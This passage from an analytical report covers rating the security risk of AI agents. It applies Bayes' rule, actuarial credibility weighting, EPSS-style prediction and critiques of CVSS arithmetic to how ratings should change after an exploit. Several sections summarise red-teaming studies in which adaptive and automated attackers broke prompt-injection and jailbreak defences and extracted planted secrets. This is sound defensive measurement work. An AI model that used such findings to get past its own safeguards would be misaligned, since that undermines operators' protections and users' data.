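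Recording the effort behind each result would fix much of this problem. For every test, successful or not, the rater can note the build and settings, the number of testers and their experience, their hours and attempts, whether they could adapt after a failure, and how they defined success. The rater can then replace "No known attacks" with either "no test on record" or something like "two experienced testers, 40 hours, 600 attempts on the default build, no success". Only the second is evidence about the agent, and its strength depends on the number of attempts. If a buyer is choosing between a few products, giving the same team the same time to test each one is better still.

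## Calculating the update: methods from insurance and probability

Once a rater knows how many attempts it took to produce an exploit, the size of the update is fairly simple to calculate, but the right method depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If it measures whether anyone can exploit the system, one valid exploit is enough to show that someone can, and a second adds nothing. If it measures how often or how cheaply attacks succeed, one exploit is only a single data point.

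### Why the same exploit moves some beliefs more than others

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 50% belief is odds of 1 to 1, and a 98% belief is odds of 49 to 1. The rule is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that attackers can exploit an agent, and the evidence is a report that someone has hijacked it, backed by a screen recording but no logs. If researchers would publish such a report for 40% of exploitable agents and, through mistakes or fakery, for 2% of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 / 0.02 = 20.

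| Belief that the agent is exploitable | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 95.2% |
| 98% | 49 | 980 | 99.9% |

The report raises the undecided rater's belief by 45 percentage points and the pessimist's by less than two. Stronger evidence doesn't change that contrast much. If another team reproduces the exploit with full logs, a false alarm becomes very unlikely and both beliefs end up near 100%, but the pessimist's started only two points below that.

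The pessimist is about right when an agent reads untrusted text and relies on its own model to ignore hidden instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks on 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had originally shown attack success rates near zero, but attackers who tailored their methods to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a similar test reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups and eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself.

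One defence in that test used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked none of the planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. A rater might reasonably start an agent with that kind of filter at 50% or lower for this sort of leak, so a valid exploit would justify a large change. The same kind of report can justify almost no change for another agent, even when the attacks are equally well documented.

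### Class rates and individual records

A method that insurers have used for more than half a century can help estimate how often attacks succeed. An insurer first sets a class rate from a customer's features, such as a driver's age and district. It then adjusts that rate using the customer's own claims, which is called experience rating. In US workers' compensation insurance, for example, an employer's premium is multiplied by a modifier that equals 1 if its losses match what the insurer expected and is higher if they were worse. The modifier is usually based on three years of losses.

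Insurers start with a rate for a customer's class and correct it using the customer's claims, because customers in the same class still differ. It is hard to tell how much of a bad record reflects the customer and how much is bad luck. In an AI risk rating, the starting rating corresponds to the class rate, and the agent's test record corresponds to the claims.

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, sets out the usual answer, which Hans Bühlmann published in 1967:

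new estimate = Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (class rate)

Z = n / (n + K)

Here n is the number of observations of this customer, and Z is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the customer's own record. With no observations, Z is 0 and the customer pays the class rate. Z approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

K is the ratio of two kinds of variation:

K = (average variance of one customer's results) / (variance of true rates between customers)

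The top of the fraction measures luck, meaning how much a single customer's results vary from one observation to the next. The bottom measures how much customers in the class really differ. If results are noisy or the customers are similar, K is large and the insurer stays close to the class rate. K is the number of observations at which the customer's own results and the class rate get equal weight, since n = K gives Z = ½.

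*A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities*, an actuarial paper, gives a rearranged version that is handy for exploits:

new estimate = class rate + Z × (own record − class rate)

The update equals the credibility weight times the surprise, which is the difference between an agent's observed record and what the rater expected from the checklist. If the two match, the estimate shouldn't change, however alarming the individual attacks look.

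This method can't be applied directly to the published AI schemes because it needs a class rate, and a score such as ChatGPT Agent's attack surface of 3.80 is not a rate. Nobody has published a way to convert an AIRQ or AIVSS score into a probability. A rater would have to use the checklist to decide which agents count as similar, then take the class rate from tests of those agents.

### A worked example with a 5% class rate

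Attack attempts either succeed or fail, which makes the calculation easy. The rater describes the likely success rates with a beta distribution, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 with two settings, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b). After x successes in n tries, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, in which a has grown by the number of successes and b by the number of failures. The new mean is

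(a + x) / (a + b + n)

Loosely speaking, the rater starts out as if they had already watched a successes and b failures.

Bühlmann's formula gives exactly the same answer when K = a + b. For Beta(1, 19), the mean is 1/20, or 5%. The average variance of a single try is 0.0452 and the variance of true rates between agents is 0.00226, so K = 0.0452 / 0.00226 = 20, which equals a + b = 1 + 19.

The table applies this starting point to several test records, including the 60 successes in 200 tries from the invented Report B.

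| Test record | Observed rate | Z | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | none | 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 success in 1 try | 100% | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| 3 successes in 50 tries | 6% | 0.71 | 5.7% |
| 0 successes in 50 tries | 0% | 0.71 | 1.4% |
| 60 successes in 200 tries | 30% | 0.91 | 27.7% |

One success in one try nearly doubles the estimate, from 1/20 to 2/21. Three successes in 50 tries barely change it, even though the longer record has far more weight, because the observed rate of 6% is close to the 5% the rater expected.

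The two records also have opposite effects on the rater's confidence. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the plausible rates are, starts at 4.8 percentage points. After 50 tries it falls to 2.8. After the lone success it rises to 6.3, because the rater now has some reason to think this agent is much worse than its class but very little information about how much worse.

But a published exploit is rarely one success in one try. If the researcher failed 40 times before making the video, the record is one success in 41 tries, and the estimate becomes 2/61, or 3.3%. The same exploit now lowers the estimate. Researchers seldom report their failures, so a rater who counts every published exploit as one success in one try will overrate the agents that attract the most scrutiny. If the number of attempts is unknown, it is better to calculate the estimate for a few plausible numbers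 than to assume there was only one.

When there are few tries, the choice of K matters as much as the evidence. Beta(0.1, 1.9) and Beta(10, 190) both have a mean of 5%, but K is 2 for the first and 200 for the second. One success in one try raises the first mean to 36.7% and the second only to 5.5%. A rater who picks K after seeing the exploit can therefore get almost any answer above 5%.

K should come from data on how much similar agents differ. In the Gray Swan competition, the models' success rates ran from 0.5% to 8.5%. If their true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, a guess that fits that range, K is about 49. One success in one try would then raise the estimate from the overall rate of 3.2% to about 5.2%. Actuaries also sometimes set K by judgement, balancing responsiveness against stability, but they do so before the claims arrive.

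Bühlmann's formula also assumes that the customer's underlying risk stays the same throughout. An extension called the Bühlmann-Straub model allows for changes in size, such as a company having 9 vehicles one year and 15 the next, by counting vehicles instead of years. A rater can likewise count attempts instead of test campaigns. The extension still assumes that each vehicle is as risky as before. When a vendor replaces the model inside an agent, the old tests were of a partly different system, so raters should give those tests less weight or leave them out.

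### The chance that a persistent attacker gets in

A persistent attacker needs only one success, and the chance of getting it depends on how sure the rater is of the rate. If the success rate is known to be exactly 5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the rate is uncertain and follows Beta(1, 19), the chance is

1 − 19 / (19 + 100) ≈ 84%

The average rate is 5% in both cases, but the second figure is lower because some agents in the class are much harder to exploit than average. About one in ten has a rate below 0.55%, and 100 tries will often fail against those agents. Agents with rates of 10% or 15% don't offset this, because 100 tries would almost certainly succeed even at 5%. Using an average rate in the repeated-tries formula therefore overstates the danger when the rate is uncertain.

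Test results affect the chance of at least one success in the next 100 tries differently from the rate per try. After one success in one try, the estimated rate is 9.5% and the chance of at least one success in the next 100 is 97.3%. After three successes in 50 tries, the figures are 5.7% and 97.4%. A determined attacker has practically the same prospects against both agents because each record makes a very low rate unlikely. Even after 50 straight failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 tries is 59%.

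Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this model on jailbreaks. They gave each harmful request its own success rate, assumed that those rates follow a beta distribution, and fitted the distribution to 100 attempts per request. They then predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

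The paper also reports that the ranking of attacks can flip as tries accumulate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to a prompt was less successful than ADV-LLM on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. In the paper's model, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N raised to the power −a, where a is the first parameter of the beta distribution. When a is 1, as in Beta(1, 19), doubling a large number of tries roughly halves the unbroken share, whereas when a is 0.3, it reduces that share by only about a fifth.

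The beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies the same method to another set of jailbreaks and reports that a single beta curve could not represent the results, in which some requests worked on nearly every attempt, others worked rarely, and a large share never worked in 100 attempts. The paper added a group of requests with a success rate of exactly zero, but the remaining requests still fitted badly. For a rater, such a group limits how much repeated attempts can achieve. If 30% of an attacker's goals are truly out of reach, the chance of success on a randomly chosen goal can't exceed 70%.

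### Attackers who learn

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays the same. An attacker who learns from failure breaks both assumptions, because later attempts build on earlier ones and improve. Attack success rates against the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* rose from near zero to above 90% without any change to the defences. Applying a credibility weight to the original tests could not have predicted that rise, however many attempts they included, because they used a different attacker.

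Attackers are also improving. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents search for injections while sharing notes and their best attempts. Every model they targeted became markedly less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. A success rate therefore applies to a particular attacker and agent at a particular date, and should be reported with a description of the attacker and the agent.

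A rater can partly fix the calculation by counting campaigns instead of prompts, where a campaign might be one skilled team working for 40 hours. If three of five such teams succeed, the record is three successes in five tries, however many prompts they typed. The learning then happens within each try, so it no longer distorts the calculation, provided that the teams don't share notes. Campaigns are expensive, so n will be small and the estimate will depend heavily on the class rate.

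### Evidence from similar systems

An exploit on one agent can also be evidence about agents that nobody has tested. Suppose that several agents use the same component to read web pages, and a rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the component has a basic weakness. If it does, 90% of the agents that use it are exploitable. If it doesn't, each agent has a 10% chance of being exploitable for reasons of its own. For any one agent, the starting estimate is

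0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%

Now someone exploits agent A. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the component is weak rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. The estimate for agent B, which nobody has touched, becomes

0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 ≈ 73%

If B then resists a thorough test, the chance of a weak component drops back to 30%, and the estimate for agent C returns to 34%. Statisticians call this pooling, and insurers do it routinely. They can apply the credibility formula to a whole class of customers as well as to a single customer, using the class's claims as the record and the average of all classes as the fallback.

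How much to pool depends on why the attack worked. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the automated attacker extracted every planted secret from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with their default safety settings on. It needed no more than ten rounds for Gemini and GPT-5.4, and longer for Claude. This suggests that current models share a weakness, though exploiting it takes more effort in some than in others. An exploit that relies on one vendor's badly configured login page would be almost no evidence about other vendors' products.

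Under Adversa AI's agent-specific rule, pooled evidence cannot affect AIRQ's penalties. It can affect only the base levels, which are whole numbers. In the example, the exploit on A more than doubles the estimate for B, but B's score will change only if the rater raises a factor by a full level. In practice, the score will often stay the same until somebody attacks B.

The rule ignores weaknesses that agents share. This matters little to a buyer who has already decided to get an agent and is choosing between two, since a weakness in both doesn't help with the choice. But a buyer deciding whether to connect any agent to the company's email mainly needs to know the general level of risk, which the rule will understate. It seems better to let a shared weakness raise the estimate for every agent that may have it, in proportion to how likely each is to have it, and to mark which part of the estimate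 comes from tests on the agent itself.

### When a fact should beat the formula

Sometimes a rater learns something that makes the formula's answer clearly wrong. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should still rely on the equation, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

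Meehl thought that people are too quick to see "broken legs", the exceptional facts that justify overriding a formula, and studies of offenders mostly support him. Prison and probation staff often score an offender on a fixed list of items, such as the Static-99R for sexual offenders or the broader Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, and may then override the resulting risk level. These overrides have generally made predictions of reoffending less accurate.

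Studies of this kind find it hard to avoid counting some correct overrides as mistakes, because staff who raise someone's risk level may then supervise that person more closely and prevent the offence. The comparison with AI ratings is also loose. The offender scales have proven value because they were built and checked against records of who reoffended. AIRQ and AIVSS have no such records behind them, so a rater loses less by overriding them. In both fields, though, people who can override a score at will may do so for reasons that don't predict anything, such as how shocking a case is. A vivid demonstration video could easily influence an AI rater in this way.

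An exploit is a broken leg if it nearly settles what the rating is trying to predict and the calculation can't properly account for it. Confirmed theft from customers using the current version on default settings would qualify. So would a free tool that lets anyone reliably take over the agent, because it would make the estimate of how much skill an attack needs obsolete. Report B is serious but isn't a broken leg, because the credibility formula already includes its 60 successes and gives 27.7%. Another prompt injection against an agent that reads web pages is even less of one, because the checklist already predicts it.

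An exploit that exposes a mistake in the checklist is a reason to correct the checklist rather than override its rating. In real broken-leg cases, where a decisive fact outside the checklist justifies an override, it helps to write down which facts qualify before any exploit appears, so that two raters would apply the override in the same way.

### How software defenders join prediction and proof

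Defenders already have such a rule for ordinary software flaws. Organisations can't fix every flaw at once, and attackers use only a small fraction of them, so defenders want to know which to fix first. For each catalogued flaw, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. Its statistical model uses the flaw's features and signs such as published attack code.

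EPSS predicts exploitation much better than severity alone. Empirical Security, which runs EPSS, compares it in *Introducing EPSS v4* with a policy of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That policy would mean fixing about half of all flaws. It would cover 74.6% of those exploited in the following 30 days, but only about 6% of the fixes would be for flaws with any exploitation activity. With EPSS, an organisation could get about the same coverage by fixing 6% of flaws, and 47% of those fixes would be for flaws with exploitation activity.

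The company released the current version, the fifth, on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. These are the developer's own figures, but even if they are too optimistic by a wide margin, version 5 would probably still do better than guessing.

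The developers of EPSS deliberately left out whether a flaw has already been exploited. When they tried including it, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, even though the missing record meant only that no sensor had seen one. They therefore kept the prediction separate and, as in Meehl's broken-leg case, told users that evidence of active exploitation "should supersede anything EPSS has to say".

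The evidence often comes from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list (KEV), kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A flaw qualifies if attackers have used it, it has a CVE number, it matters to US government systems or critical infrastructure, and a fix or workaround exists. A listed flaw can still have a low EPSS score. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* explains that people vet KEV entries by hand at a single point in time, while EPSS scores keep changing with new data. A flaw that spies used once two years ago belongs on the list, but attackers may well not use it next month.

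KEV has gaps, too. In December 2024 it held 1,228 flaws, about 0.5% of the catalogue, while an earlier study had put the share of flaws with observed exploitation at about 5%. The list's narrow scope explains some of the difference. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, proposed a way to estimate what is missing. Their LEV score is the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw, and it comes from the flaw's past EPSS scores:

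LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ)

Each p is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day window, and the last p is scaled down if its window is incomplete. The calculation has the same form as the one for the probability of at least one success in repeated trials. It gives a lower bound because EPSS doesn't account for past exploitation, which tends to make further exploitation more likely.

One example is a flaw in a WordPress plugin. Its EPSS score was around 0.05 for most of the 20 windows and never exceeded 0.16. Each published score implies a chance of no observed exploitation in that window. Multiplying these chances gives 30% for the whole period, so LEV is 0.70. A defender who looked only at the latest monthly score, 0.08, would have thought the flaw a minor concern.

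Mell and Spring then combine the three sources by taking the largest:

composite = max(EPSS, KEV, LEV)

KEV counts as 1 for a listed flaw and 0 otherwise. If the WordPress flaw is not on the list, its composite is 0.70, and it becomes 1 the day CISA lists it. A listing therefore overrides the prediction, but a missing entry never lowers it.

The composite is not the probability of any single event, because EPSS covers the next month and the other two inputs cover the past. Mell and Spring accept this because they want to fix flaws that attackers have already used as well as flaws that they are about to use. LEV also treats the windows as independent once EPSS has been taken into account, so small errors in the monthly scores can build up, and its margin of error is unknown. Even with a threshold as low as 0.1, LEV identified less than 60% of the flaws on CISA's list. It is useful for finding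 candidates that the list has missed, but it can't replace the list.

Most of the inputs are missing for AI agents. EPSS is trained on data from sensors that monitor for attacks on about 12,000 different flaws a month, and no comparable network exists for prompt injection. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that even the software scores leave out how a flaw would affect a given organisation, and CISA's 2026 directive to federal agencies moves away from deadlines based on CVSS alone.

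A rater can still borrow the design, using a predicted rate from the credibility formula and a separate list of agents that real attackers have compromised. A laboratory exploit should count toward the predicted rate, but it should not put an agent on the list. Mell and Spring argue that exploitation by real attackers makes further exploitation likely because it shows that attackers found the flaw useful, built a working tool and could reach real targets with it. A laboratory demonstration usually shows only that a working attack exists. Taking the maximum also requires every input to be a probability, and the levels and penalties in today's AI ratings are not probabilities.

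## Adding and averaging ranked categories

The levels and penalties in AIRQ and AIVSS are ranked categories with numbers attached. Level 3 for tool execution is worse than level 2, but neither publisher has shown how much worse. Both publishers still add and multiply these numbers, so a rater needs to know which of the results to trust.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by how freely someone can change the numbers without losing information.

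| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | What the numbers can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any new numbers in the same order | "Anna beat Ben" |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit | "Monday's rise was twice Tuesday's" |
| Ratio | Attack success rate | Multiplying by a positive number | "Attacks succeed twice as often on this agent" |

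(His fourth type, the nominal scale, only names things, like the numbers on football shirts.)

A conclusion drawn from ordinal numbers is safe only if it stays true however the levels are renumbered, as long as their order is kept. "Most of this agent's factors are at level 2 or above" passes this test. Conclusions based on a sum or an average often fail it, because they depend on the gaps between the numbers, which someone chose rather than measured.

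### Two agents that change places

AIVSS scores each of its ten factors as 0 for none, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full. Suppose agent X has two factors at full and agent Y has five at partial, with the rest at none.

| Value of "partial" | Agent X | Agent Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | Y |
| 0.4 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | X |

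The half point given for a "partial" rating is an obvious choice but not a measured value, and the right value probably differs between factors. For example, an agent that acts alone only in sandboxes gets half a point for autonomy, though it may well pose much less than half the danger of one that acts alone in production.

Some rankings stay the same whatever "partial" is worth. If one agent has at least as many factors at full as another, and at least as many at partial or above, its sum can't be lower. An agent with two factors at full and three at partial therefore never scores below X or Y. This test can't rank X against Y, because X has more factors at full and Y has more at partial or above. The test also assumes that all ten factors matter equally, which is true in AIVSS but not in AIRQ, where the weights run from 7% to 15%.

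### What a fixed penalty adds

The spacing between levels also affects updates. AIRQ adds 1.0 to a factor's level when someone demonstrates an attack in a research environment, whatever the level was before. The table shows how much that could change the risk under two invented sets of risks, where the risk is the chance that an attacker gets in through that feature within a year. The risk rises with the level in both sets, so a rater can't tell from the order of the levels which set is right.

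| Level before the exploit | If risk rises in equal steps | If risk triples at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% to 20% | 1% to 3% |
| 2 | 20% to 30% | 3% to 9% |
| 3 | 30% to 40% | 9% to 27% |
| 4 | 40% to 50% | 27% to 81% |

If the levels are equally spaced, the exploit always adds ten percentage points, but if each level's value is three times the one below, it adds two points to an agent at level 1 and 54 to an agent at level 4.

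There is a possible justification for a fixed penalty. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds, and multiplying odds is the same as adding on a logarithmic scale:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(likelihood ratio)

If the odds tripled with each AIRQ level, adding 1.0 would be correct for any exploit with a likelihood ratio of 3. The levels of Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale are meant to rise exponentially, but Adversa AI has not shown that AIRQ's levels do. The penalties are also ranked categories. A laboratory attack adds twice as much as a theoretical one, and that factor of two is a judgement.

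### The dispute over the CVSS formula

Security specialists have argued about this kind of arithmetic for years, mostly over version 3 of CVSS. To score a flaw, an analyst answers eight questions by choosing among ranked categories, and each answer has a number. For example, an attack over the internet gets 0.85, and one that requires physical access gets 0.2. Total loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability gets 0.56, partial loss 0.22 and no loss 0. If the damage stays within one system, the score is the sum of two parts:

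exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

V, X, P and U are the numbers for the attack's route, its complexity, the privileges it needs and whether a user must act for it to work. C, I and A are the numbers for the three losses. The analyst rounds the sum up to the next tenth, with a maximum of 10. The eighth question is whether the damage can spread to other systems. If it can, the analyst uses a more complicated formula, which includes a term raised to the 15th power.

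*Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that nobody had justified this formula, either formally or with data. The group repeated the argument in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). One of the group, Art Manion, sat on the committee that maintains CVSS. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he objects that the equations amount to sums like "fastest + fastest", and says the committee hadn't properly recorded, even internally, how it arrived at them. He also objects to the fixed weights, which treat an outage and a data leak as equal even though an outage can be far worse for the operator of a safety-critical machine.

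The eight questions allow 2,592 combinations of answers, and a scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in tenths has only 101 values, so very different flaws end up with the same score. These three all get 7.5:

| Flaw | Exploitability | Impact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can read all the data | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.48 |
| Anyone on the internet can shut the service down | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.48 |
| A difficult attack that needs a user's click gives full control | 1.62 | 5.87 | 7.49 |

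CVSS-SIG, the committee that maintains CVSS, listed this "many-to-one scoring" among the formula's problems while drafting version 2, which came out in 2007. Analysts publish the eight answers next to the score, but anyone who sorts a list by score alone won't see them.

### NIST's test of the formula

The best evidence for the formula comes from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022). Its second author, Jonathan Spring, also led the 2018 critique.

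According to the report, committee members sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity in 2014 and 2015 and decided which range of scores each level should get. They then hired mathematicians to work out the formula, which was supposed to put each flaw in its range. The mathematicians couldn't make every flaw fit, so the committee accepted misses of up to 0.5 points. It never published the data, so nobody else could check the result.

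Mell and colleagues therefore ran a new test using the 66 combinations of answers that covered 90% of the scored flaws in the US government's vulnerability database. Twelve committee members, including Spring, compared the combinations two at a time and said whether one was much worse than the other, worse, or equally severe. They were told to use their own judgement and not the existing scores. This took each member three and a half hours on average. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one, with 16 groups of equally severe combinations. The team then looked for the smallest changes to the CVSS scores that would make them consistent with that ranking.

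The changes were small, averaging 0.13 points, with a maximum of 0.40. Only one of the 66 combinations was in the wrong severity band. It scored 6.8 (medium), but the experts' ranking put it at about 7.2 (high).

That result supports using the formula to rank flaws, but it provides very little evidence about the spacing between scores, because many sets of scores would fit the experts' ranking and the team chose the one closest to CVSS. The test also measured agreement with the maintainers' opinions, not with any record of damage, and it left out the other 2,430 combinations with a score above zero. Mell and colleagues accept the critics' main point, that arithmetic of this kind is usually invalid. They defend the scores only as a way to rank flaws, which is about all their evidence supports.

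### Raters who disagree with themselves

Even a perfect formula needs consistent answers. On average, any two of the twelve CVSS experts in the NIST study disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of flaws, and they ranked the two flaws in opposite orders on 14.4% of pairs. One expert repeated the whole exercise and gave different answers on 27.9% of pairs.

Ordinary users aren't consistent either. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024). When 59 of them rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% changed at least one severity rating. The share of individual ratings that changed could be much lower. The study was designed to give each person four flaws, so if every rating had the same independent chance of changing, a chance of about 25% would produce the 68%.

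The participants disagreed most about the attack's route, whether it requires user interaction, and whether the damage can spread to other systems. A typical cross-site scripting flaw, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that then runs in a visitor's browser, scores 6.1 (medium) if the analyst decides that it requires user interaction and 7.2 (high) if not. Raters of AI agents will face the same question. In the Atlas attack, the victim had to open the attacker's page and ask for a summary, and two careful raters could disagree about whether that counts as user interaction.

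Wunder and colleagues found that errors depended more on the design of CVSS than on the rater's experience. Thirty percent of the participants had never read the documentation, which probably contributed to the errors. About 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% found it useful.

Organisations can disagree by much more than individuals do. *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) describes a flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The curl security team rated the flaw low because an attack needed unusual circumstances, but CISA, which adds scores to the public catalogue, gave it 9.1, or critical.

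A rater who responds to an exploit by starting again from a blank form will probably change some answers for unrelated reasons, and those changes will look like part of the update. It is better to keep the old answers and change only the ones that the exploit bears on. If other answers look wrong, the rater should correct them first and publish that correction separately.

### How version 4 builds its scores

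CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a method based on expert comparisons. FIRST (2023), the organisation that owns CVSS, describes the method in its user guide. The new version has more questions, with about 15 million possible combinations of answers. The developers sorted these into 270 groups and asked experts to compare examples from different groups. They used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts then set the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical in that ranking. Finally, the developers spread the groups in each band across that band's scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for high. A small adjustment separates combinations within a group.

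This answers much of the criticism. The order now comes from people comparing flaws rather than from multiplying numbers nobody can explain. Version 4 also removes the troublesome question about damage to other systems by grading those losses separately.

The spacing between scores is still arbitrary, because it depends partly on how many groups lie between them. The high band has 20 possible scores. If 10 groups fall in it, neighbouring groups end up about 0.2 apart, and if 40 do, many have to share a score. Inconsistent answers from raters are also as much of a problem as before.

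CERT/CC, the security centre at Carnegie Mellon where Manion worked, publishes its own version of the system as a decision table that gives a severity band and no numerical score. According to Kaspersky's *All about CVSS*, many software vendors and vulnerability registries still publish version 3.1 scores. That is awkward for AIVSS, because OWASP requires raters to start from a version 4.0 score and tells them not to use an older one.

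### Risk matrices, and a defence of breaking the rules

Similar complaints apply to the risk matrix, a grid with ranked categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Suppose "likely" means a chance of 10% or more, and "severe" means a loss of at least $1 million. A 9% chance of losing $9 million is unlikely and severe, with an expected loss of $810,000. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is likely and severe, with an expected loss of $121,000. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, although the first has almost seven times the expected loss.

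Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are a general problem. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks. When more likely events tend to be less severe, as is common, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

Douglas Hubbard and Dylan Evans reviewed the wider evidence in *Problems with Scoring Methods and Ordinal Scales in Risk Assessment* (2010) and concluded that the benefits people see in scoring methods are probably illusory in most cases, partly because people interpret words like "likely" very differently. They recommended replacing the categories with probabilities.

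The critics at Carnegie Mellon, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), instead proposed a method in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that uses categories throughout and ends in a decision about what to do. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities* defends this choice on the grounds that numbers are more useful when there is data and people agree on how to measure, and neither is yet true of software flaws.

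Both camps seem right about different parts of an AI agent's rating. A well-documented exploit comes with a count of attempts and successes, so a rater can treat its success rate as a measured quantity. There is no comparable data on how dangerous long-term memory makes an agent, so that item is better left as a category.

The rules about scales may also be too strict. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal numbers often gives useful results. Paul Velleman and Leland Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), arguing that the right scale depends on the question as well as on the numbers. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and number 126 won. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people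 in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest had ticket 56 and realised he had come too early to win, which uses only the order. An analyst who treated the tickets only as names would have missed a fair estimate of the attendance.

On this view, adding up ranked categories is fine if the total is useful, as it has been with offender checklists such as the Static-99R. If attackers compromised agents with high AIVSS or AIRQ scores more often than agents with low scores, that would be a good answer to the critics, however arbitrary the spacing between categories. The publishers can't rely on this defence until somebody collects records that show such a pattern.

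### AIVSS's advice to read bands

OWASP accepts much of this criticism in the documentation for AIVSS v0.8. It warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in real harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and it tells raters never to average scores across findings. However, AIVSS itself relies on an average of ordinal numbers. Raters add this uplift to the CVSS score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

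The middle term is the average of the ten factors. (The threat multiplier depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and defaults to 0.97.) The first term is also a problem because it treats the distance between a CVSS score and 10 as a real quantity. The NIST study defends CVSS scores only as a ranking, so it doesn't support this step. CERT/CC's *Current state of practice* predicts that schemes that add questions to CVSS will inherit its inconsistency. It doesn't mention AIVSS, but AIVSS is such a scheme because it adds ten questions.

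OWASP advises raters to go by severity bands and ignore the decimals. They should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical, but act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because 7.0 is the boundary between medium and high. This sensibly discourages arguments over a tenth of a point, but the band still depends on the sum. Suppose agents X and Y from the earlier example have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 6.0 and no mitigations.

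| Agent | Sum of factors | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 6.8 | Medium |
| Y, with "partial" at 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | High |
| Y, with "partial" at 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.6 | Medium |

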